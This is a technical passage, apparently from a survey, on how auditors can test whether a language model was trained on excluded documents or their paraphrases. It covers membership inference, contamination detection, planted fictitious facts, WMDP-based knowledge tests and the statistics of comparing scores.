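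For the relatives in the second row, the test gave almost no evidence of whether a model had trained on the exact passage, but it detected training on the family well. When the exact passage was absent, the loss distinguished models trained on its relatives from models trained without them, with an AUC of 0.98.

Removing near-duplicates didn't solve the problem. The researchers deleted all families with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.80, the usual threshold, and retrained the model. The test still gave false reports for 92% to 99% of the passages whose relatives remained.

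These results matter to a verifier with a list of excluded papers. If a developer left out a paper but kept a permitted news article that quoted long passages from it, the test might flag the paper even though the developer had kept its promise to exclude it. A sentence about another town's clock tower could cause the same kind of error if it used the same template as the sentence about Veldmoor.

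The overall false-positive rate depends on how common relatives are. If a share π of the absent documents have relatives in the data, the rate is

(1 − π) × (rate without relatives) + π × (rate with relatives).

With π = 0.1 and rates of 5% and 88%, the false report rate is about 13%, more than twice the 5% the verifier intended. Liu and colleagues found that raising the threshold to allow for relatives removes most of the test's power. When they kept false reports at 5% even with relatives present, detection of the exact passage fell from 34% to zero if it had no relatives in the data, and from 99% to 17% if it did.

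Another remedy is to include the relatives when setting the threshold, but the verifier has to find them first. For passages with eight relatives, the false-positive rate was 70% when one was included, 19% with two and 6% with four. Liu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report that a family was present, and to judge whether the exact document was present only if they can rule out near-copies.

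The 10% figure for paraphrases was only 5 percentage points above the intended rate, so a model trained on these paraphrases looked much like one that had never been trained on the content. If the test had responded to meaning as strongly as to wording, the figure would have been close to 88%. For a verifier who wants to catch paraphrases, the 10% is a failure to detect them, not a low rate of false alarms.

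More intensive training can make paraphrases detectable. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for several passes on news articles, with families of paraphrases that shared almost no five-token runs with the originals. The originals were left out of the training data, but the model's loss on them predicted, with an AUC of 0.89, whether their paraphrases had been included. This shows that a text's meaning can leave a detectable trace without its wording, at least in a small model. But the researchers could compare models trained with and without each family, whereas an outside verifier usually has only one model and no version trained without the paraphrases.

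### Doubts about membership tests on large models

Some objections to these tests apply even when the text hasn't been rewritten. Many published tests compared texts from before a model was trained with texts written later. A test can score well on such a comparison by picking up changes in vocabulary or subject, without detecting any memorization. Ertan and colleagues note that several studies found that high AUCs often came from such differences. Their own word-count control, which never uses the model, checks for this problem. Its AUC of about 0.51 suggests that their other results don't have this flaw.

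Ertan and colleagues also describe membership tests as largely ineffective on pretraining data, because a model typically reads each text only once. The mosaic-memory experiments support this view. A single copy of a passage gave an AUC of only about 0.6, even though the researchers tested the model right after training it on fewer than 9 million tokens. A pretraining run can cover trillions of tokens, and the evidence on forgetting suggests that the trace of an early document would fade.

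A third objection is that the test's threshold is hard to set. To know how often a given threshold would lead to a false accusation, the verifier needs to know how the same model would have scored if it had not trained on the document, and retraining a large commercial model to find out is too expensive. Liu and colleagues cite a position paper by Zhang, Das and others, who say in its title that membership tests "Cannot Prove that a Model was Trained on Your Data". Liu and colleagues add that near-duplicates would still be a problem even if the verifier could have the model retrained.

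Defenders of membership tests can partly answer these objections with traps. Whoever sets a trap can generate many similar passages, insert some at random and keep the rest for comparison, which addresses both the difference between old and new texts and the choice of threshold. The benchmark BIG-bench similarly includes a unique string of characters in its files, so that honest developers can filter them out and others can check later whether a model trained on them. But traps work poorly against rewriting, because a translator or paraphraser would have no reason to preserve a meaningless string, and a made-up passage would lose much of its distinctive wording.

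Another answer is to combine weak evidence from many documents, which is called dataset inference. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 excluded documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the developer used none of them, the test should flag about 10. At the ratio test's detection rates from the LoRA experiment, it would flag about 172 if the developer had trained on all the originals and about 58 if it had trained on paraphrases of them all. If errors on different documents were independent, the count of 10 would usually vary by only about three, and 58 flags would be strong evidence.

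This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is 1% for documents of this kind. To check that, the verifier would need similar papers that the developer certainly didn't use. The verifier would also have to rule out the possibility that the flags came from related texts the developer was allowed to use. The calculation also assumes that the developer used the whole list. If the developer had trained on paraphrases of only 50 documents, the expected number of flags would be about 12, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from the 10 expected from false positives alone.

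Access to checkpoints also helps, because a verifier can then use Choi and colleagues' memorization score. The score uses each document as its own comparison, so it depends less on how easy the document already was to predict. Testing the original would still be a poor way to detect training on a paraphrase that shares little of its wording.

One could also test the model with several paraphrases of each excluded document, in case one resembles the text the developer used. Ertan and colleagues suggest studying this. Shilov and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2024, averaging the scores of the original trap and its fuzzy duplicates, and found no real benefit. But the duplicates were all close to the original, so the experiment provides little evidence about paraphrases that differ more.

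### What a negative result is worth

The value of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the developer had used the document. Suppose that a verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular paper, and that the ratio test at a 1% false-positive rate finds nothing. If the developer could only have used the original, the chance falls to

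(0.2 × 0.83) / (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 17%.

If the developer would have used a paraphrase, 0.83 becomes 0.94 and the chance falls only to about 19%. The negative result is weak evidence in the first case and almost no evidence in the second. These figures come from LoRA fine-tuning with three passes over the text. A negative result would be more informative after full fine-tuning and less informative after a single pass early in pretraining.

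A negative result is more informative across a long list of documents. If 1,000 documents produced about 10 flags, the verifier would have good reason to doubt that the developer had recently fine-tuned the model on all the originals, and some reason to doubt that it had used close paraphrases of them all. The result would be very weak evidence against the use of a few documents. It would also be weak evidence against the use of translations, which share even less wording with the originals and which a different contamination test failed to detect in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

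A verifier can reasonably report that the tests found no sign of heavy training on the original wording, if they also state how large an effect the tests could have detected. Reporting that the excluded content was absent from the training data would be a mistake.

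## Testing a model for knowledge instead of wording

A rewrite changes a document's wording but keeps its facts, so a verifier could test a model for the facts. A model trained on the French sentence about Veldmoor's clock tower might have an unremarkable loss on the English original, yet still answer "Ilse Tarn" when asked who built the tower. However, the developer's promise was about the source, and a correct answer doesn't show where the model learned the fact.

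### Cutting off the reasoning

Some contamination tests are designed to work on paraphrases. A modern model can solve a problem it has never trained on by writing out its reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether it solved the problem or remembered the answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore stop the model from writing out its reasoning. With an open model, they begin the reply with "The final answer is", so the model can only fill in an answer. With a commercial model, they add an instruction to give only the answer.

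A good model can do some arithmetic without writing down the steps, so Lan and colleagues also write a reference version of each question, with new wording and new numbers. In one original question, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the books average 160 pages. In the reference version, five notebooks make a 15-inch stack with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. A model that has memorized the first answer will do better on the original, while one that does the arithmetic should do about equally well on both.

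They tried this on two mathematics models whose developers had disclosed training on the practice questions of GSM8K and MATH. For a clean comparison, they used GSM1K, a similar set published after the models' training cutoff. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly without reasoning.

| Model and question set | Reference version | Original | Original numbers, new wording |
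|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 21.7 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 20.4 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 31.3 | 49.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 18.3 | 16.0 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 22.2 | 23.3 | not reported |

When the questions they had trained on were reworded, the models kept between 57% and 70% of their advantage. They had almost no advantage on GSM1K to begin with.

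A verifier faces the reverse situation, in which the model trained on a paraphrase and the verifier has the original. Lan and colleagues also tested this case. They wrote six paraphrases of each question in half of a question set, fine-tuned a model on them, and tested it with the original wording. They did this once with hard mathematics problems and once with a mixture of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions. Both times, the method clearly separated the half whose paraphrases the model had trained on from the other half.

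They report results as a "contamination confidence", which they calculate from the p-value of the difference between the original and reference scores:

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) and C = B / (B + 1), for p below 1/e.

B is the largest Bayes factor the p-value could support, so the data are at most B times as probable with contamination as without it. For p = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and C is about 0.71. The trained halves had C values close to 1 and the untrained halves had values between 0.50 and 0.64, where 0.5 means no evidence. The name "confidence" overstates what C shows, because C is an upper limit and assumes a 50% chance of contamination beforehand. A verifier who initially put that chance at 10% and got p = 0.05 should raise it to no more than 21%.

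The method works better for calculations than for facts. A reference question needs a different correct answer at the same difficulty, and changing the numbers in a word problem provides one. Changing 1742 to 1763 in a question about Veldmoor gives the question a false premise. Recalling a date also takes little reasoning, so there is little for the method to cut off. Lan and colleagues say that their reference questions are limited to numerical tasks, and that commercial models may become less likely to answer without reasoning.

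### Comparing scores on equivalent questions

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, leave the model's reasoning alone and compare its score on a benchmark with its score on an equivalent set of questions. Two sets are rarely equally hard, so they first run about 20 well-known models on both and fit a curve H that predicts a benchmark score from a score on the equivalent set. The estimated contamination of a model is

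δ = (score on the benchmark) − H(score on the equivalent set).

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the equivalent set. The curve predicts 37% on the benchmark, but the model gets 72%, so δ is 35 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on how the equivalent set was made. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 46 models on benchmark questions in their original wording and 15 on rewordings. When the equivalent set consisted of rewordings, the method caught 89.1% of the 46. It isn't designed to catch the other 15 this way, because a model trained on a rewording does well on both versions. When the equivalent set consisted of new questions of the same type, the method caught all but one of the 61 models (98.4%), so it caught at least 14 of the 15 trained only on rewordings.

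That is a strong result for detecting rewritten test questions, but it doesn't carry over to detecting excluded documents. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a high score that fails to generalize, regardless of what was in the training data. This definition suits someone comparing models, who wants to know whether a score is misleading. But a model that trained on an excluded paper in ten different wordings could learn to answer any question about it. It would then do as well on new questions as on old ones, so δ would be near zero and the definition would count the model as uncontaminated.

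A verifier could also compare a model's scores on questions about the excluded papers with its scores on questions about permitted papers in the same field. If a model did much better on the excluded papers than other models with the same score on the permitted ones, that would be suspicious. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't test this use, and one of their results shows how it could wrongly flag a model. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its score on MathQA predicted. The researchers suspect the format was the cause, because GSM8K lets a model reason before answering and MathQA, as they ran it, doesn't.

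Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, apply a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One question shows a road and asks for the speed limit. An image generator redraws the scene with a different number on the sign, so the correct option changes from 35 to 45. To produce such pairs, the researchers

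1. choose one of the wrong options at random to become the right one;
2. have GPT-4o describe a version of the picture in which that option is correct;
3. have the generator draw it, keeping the outlines of the original;
4. discard any picture that doesn't clearly support the new answer.

Of the 1,500 questions in the MMStar benchmark, 478 remained. A clean Qwen2-VL model scored 62% on the originals and 78% on the altered questions. Copies trained on the benchmark scored between 78% and 99% on the originals but 55% to 71% on the altered questions. In this experiment, both clean models did better on the altered questions than on the originals, and every contaminated model did worse.

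The altered questions were much easier, though. The clean models gained 16 and 32 points on them, so a lightly contaminated model might also gain a few points, and a rule that flags only falling scores would miss it. The models in these main experiments trained on the benchmark itself, so the results don't show how the method handles training on paraphrases. The method also assumes, like *ConStat*, that a model with general knowledge of the subject is uncontaminated.

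### Membership scores based on meaning

A membership test can also give credit for words that are close in meaning to the original's. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, do this in SimMIA, a test for models that return only text and no probabilities. At each word of a document, SimMIA gives the model everything before that word and samples the next word, usually 100 times. The word's score is

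s = average of ½(1 + cos(a, b)),

where a is the embedding of the real word and b the embedding of a sampled one. If the Veldmoor sentence continues with "money" and the model produces "funds", the sample earns most of the credit. SimMIA then repeats the procedure with several unrelated passages placed in front of the document and calculates

SimMIA = −average of (s with the unrelated passages / s without them).

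The unrelated passages tend to lower s more for documents that the model trained on, which gives those documents a higher final score.

On WikiMIA, a common test set, SimMIA had an average AUC of 0.72 to 0.73, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for an earlier text-only method. It isn't clear that the use of meaning caused this improvement, because a version that gave credit only for exact words did even better, at 0.78 to 0.80. On another test set, MIMIR, that version did 6 to 8 points worse than the meaning-based one. Yi and Li also built a newer set to test commercial models, using Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as the training texts and events from 2025 as the texts outside the training data. Its results may therefore reflect the age of the texts instead of memorization.

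Yi and Li's main experiments did not test a model trained on rewritten text. SimMIA may not do well on one, because it accepts synonyms only in the same positions as the original words. A model trained on a paraphrase that starts with Veldmoor's salt tax and ends with the builder would learn a different order. Numbers are another problem, because different numbers such as 1724 and 1742 may have similar embeddings. For this reason, Yi and Li required exact matches for numbers in mathematical text.

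Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, look for traces of a whole dataset in a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as emotions. A dataset might use the word "exam" mostly in fearful sentences, and a classifier trained on it would then associate "exam" with fear. The verifier trains a second classifier on the suspect dataset alone, then measures how strongly it and the audited classifier link each keyword to each category. A high correlation between the two sets of measurements suggests that the audited classifier was also trained on the dataset.

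The method had an AUC of 0.98 on emotion datasets. On collections of English by non-native writers, it did about 3% worse than the best existing test, which the researchers attribute to those collections sharing fewer keywords. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it on classifiers with only 14 million weights and did not include rewritten datasets in their main experiments. A close paraphrase might keep enough keywords for the method to work, but a translation would keep very few. Gobeajă and colleagues also warn that a similar dataset may score highly even if the model never trained on it, which is the same problem that near-duplicates cause.

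### Accuracy and robustness to tampering

If membership tests can't distinguish a document from its near-copies, one could redefine membership to include any document sufficiently close to a text in the training data. The false reports caused by paraphrases would then be correct. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, show that this doesn't make the tests reliable when someone has tampered with the training data.

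They measure a test's advantage by how much higher it scores documents that are present, in this wider sense, than documents that are absent. They then consider the worst possible tampering that leaves every document's true status unchanged. Their theorem is

advantage on clean data + advantage on tampered data ≤ δ*,

where δ* is an error term that is smaller the more effective the tampering is. If δ* were zero and a test scored present documents 0.3 higher on clean data, it would score them at least 0.3 lower than absent documents on tampered data. A test that is more accurate on clean data can therefore be more misleading on tampered data.

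Their experiments support this. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and counted a document as present if the data included a text whose embedding similarity to it was at least 0.9. The ratio test did best on clean data, with an AUC of 0.63 on one dataset. On tampered data, its AUC was 0.28, which is worse than chance. Dataset inference also failed, with its p-value for documents that were present rising from 0.03 to 0.97.

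The theorem is about worst-case tampering and doesn't imply that a test is useless on ordinary data. The experiments covered only fine-tuning. But the researchers considered an outsider who plants text on the web to embarrass an honest developer. A dishonest developer has far more control over its own data, so a membership test is safer as a supplement to checks on the declared dataset than as a substitute for them.

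### Facts planted in advance

An invented fact should survive rewriting better than a copyright trap, because a faithful rewrite has to include it. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dessert called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and containing pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model listed plausible values for each attribute, and the researchers picked one. Another model then wrote many different documents about the pie.

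To find out whether a model had trained on these documents, they compared its loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 control statements that had other attributes, such as France instead of Argentina:

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the controls) / (standard deviation of the controls).

A z of −1.7 or lower would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A verifier can also ask the model where Heritage Pie comes from.

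Choosing the attributes at random makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the chance of a correct guess is known. If each attribute is drawn from a list of 50, a model that has never trained on the planted text has a 1 in 50 chance of naming any given one correctly, regardless of what other text about pies it trained on. Its chance of naming all four is 1 in 6,250,000. A question about real biology has no such baseline, because a model can learn the answer from many other sources.

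In the most realistic experiment, Cui and colleagues continued training OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text with 1,000 documents about the pie mixed in. The z-score was −5.4. They then fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the z-score was still −4.6. When they asked the fine-tuned model plain questions about the pie, it gave the planted attribute 76.5% of the time.

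In two smaller experiments, they used models of 160 million weights to compare exact repeats, paraphrases, separately written documents, and documents in different styles such as news stories and forum posts. More variety made the planted fact somewhat harder to detect, but the difference mostly disappeared as they added more documents. Variety also kept the documents from being removed as duplicates. The longest phrase shared by the separately written ones was "The Heritage Pie is a", and standard filters left them in the data.

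This is encouraging, but the researchers produced all the versions themselves and made sure each one was about the pie. They didn't test what happens when a developer later rewrites a document in which the planted fact is a minor detail. A translator would probably keep the fact, a summarizer might not, and a program that checks claims before rewriting them might remove it as false. Planting several unrelated facts would make it more likely that at least one survives. If a rewrite kept each of three facts with an independent probability of one half, at least one would survive 87.5% of the time.

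One planted sentence in one paper may also be too little text for this test to detect. The documents about the pie made up roughly half a percent of the added training text, a far larger share. In the smaller experiments, it took 256 documents in 100 million tokens to get a significant result at every document length, and the signal weakened as the researchers added more ordinary data. A verifier could instead have the same fact planted throughout a collection, but a positive result would then be evidence of training on the collection, not on any particular document.

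Like the radioactive watermarks in a teacher's output, planted facts must be in place before the developer gathers the text, so they are no use for papers that have already circulated for years. Scientific publishers are also unlikely to welcome false statements in their papers. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the planted text on a web page so that only scrapers collect it, but a developer who got the paper elsewhere would miss it.

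### Measuring hazardous knowledge directly

Most dangerous documents contain no planted facts, so a verifier may have to test for the dangerous knowledge itself. The usual test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The verifier counts the model's correct answers, and the test works equally well whether the model learned from an original, a translation or another model's summary.

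WMDP, however, tests knowledge of subjects, not specific documents, so a model could have trained on an excluded paper that none of the questions cover. To check a promise about specific documents, the verifier would need new questions based on those documents, and would have to keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in training data.

A low score also doesn't prove that a developer kept the material out of training. *Distinguishable Deletion*, a paper on unlearning, uses accuracy on WMDP to judge whether a method has suppressed hazardous knowledge, and accuracy on MMLU to check that the model still knows other things. A developer could therefore train on material it had promised to exclude, apply unlearning afterwards, and get much the same score as a developer who had left the material out. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions can also score badly while knowing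 the answers.

Fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases, because unlearned knowledge can come back quickly, as it did in the Korean experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues. A verifier could fine-tune the audited model on a small amount of text about the excluded subject and compare its progress with that of a model known to lack the knowledge, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

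The fine-tuning text must not teach the model the answers, or the verifier will measure what the model learned from fine-tuning instead of what it already knew. One solution is to fine-tune on questions about permitted papers and test on questions about excluded ones, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did with the two halves of their invented biographies.

Even then, a negative result would be weak evidence, because a model trained on only one wording of a text may be able to recite it and still fail questions about it. Fine-tuning also requires the weights, or a developer willing to run it for the verifier.

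### Knowledge without the excluded source

A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can learn a paper's facts without training on the paper. Textbooks, review articles and lecture notes repeat much of what specialist papers contain, and a developer may be free to train on all of them. A model may also infer a fact that no single training text states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studies whether models can infer censored information from hints scattered across many training documents. In one experiment, a model inferred from such hints that an unnamed city was Paris, and then used this to answer other questions about the city. Models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could define f and calculate its inverse.

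The models did this without any examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning. The tasks had simple answers, and identifying a city is much simpler than reconstructing a laboratory procedure. But the results show that a model can learn a fact that no document in its training data states. A verifier who demanded a source for every such fact might be asking for a document that doesn't exist.

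The source of a model's knowledge matters most when a promise names documents. A developer who promised only to exclude certain papers may have kept that promise even if the model can answer questions about their contents. If a regulation instead said that a model must not be able to answer certain questions, a high score would show a violation whatever the source.

### A 12-point difference

Suppose that a verifier writes 200 four-option questions based on the excluded documents. A reference model trained on the declared dataset answers 60 correctly, or 30%, and the audited model answers 84, or 42%. Together they answer 144 of 400 correctly, or 36%. If they were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be

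√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.048,

so z = 0.12/0.048 = 2.5, and a difference this large in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 to 21 points.

Because both models answered the same questions, a paired test would be better. It uses only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the audited model alone was right on 44 and the reference model alone on 20, then

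z = (44 − 20) / √(44 + 20) = 3.0,

and the probability falls to about 0.3%.

Both calculations allow for luck in the choice of questions, but not for luck in training. Two honest runs on the same data can produce models with different scores. If those scores typically had a standard deviation of 4 points, the first z would become approximately

12 / √(4.8² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 1.6,

which would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The verifier can estimate this variation only by training several reference models.

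If the difference holds up, the audited model contains more knowledge of the excluded documents' contents, but there could still be several innocent explanations.

| Explanation | A possible check |
|---|---|
| The audited model is larger or trained for longer, so it learned more from the same permitted text. | Compare both models on questions about permitted papers of similar difficulty. |
| It is better at inferring facts from scattered hints. | Ask about arbitrary details, such as sample sizes, that nobody could infer. |
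| It is better at multiple-choice tests and eliminates weak options. | Ask the questions without options. |
| The developer forgot to declare a permitted textbook that covers the same facts. | Ask about details that appear only in the excluded papers. |
| The questions, or very similar ones, leaked into the training data. | Write new questions and keep them secret. |
| The model could search the web during the test. | Run it without tools. |

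The first explanation is hard to rule out because training a reference model that matches the audited model would mean repeating the whole expensive training run. A verifier who could afford that would learn more by comparing the weights. In practice, the reference model would probably be smaller, and the verifier would have to estimate how much the difference in size matters.

A sample of 200 questions is also too small to detect modest differences reliably. If the two models' true scores were 30% and 35%, the unpaired test would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,400 questions per model, slightly more than the biology part of WMDP contains.

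The comparison also misses rewrites that the developer declared. If the developer put the French sentence about Veldmoor in the declared dataset, the reference model trains on it too, and both models learn who built the tower. A difference in scores can reveal only knowledge that the declared data doesn't explain. To measure what a declared rewrite contributed, the verifier would have to search the data for it, remove it, and train another reference model.
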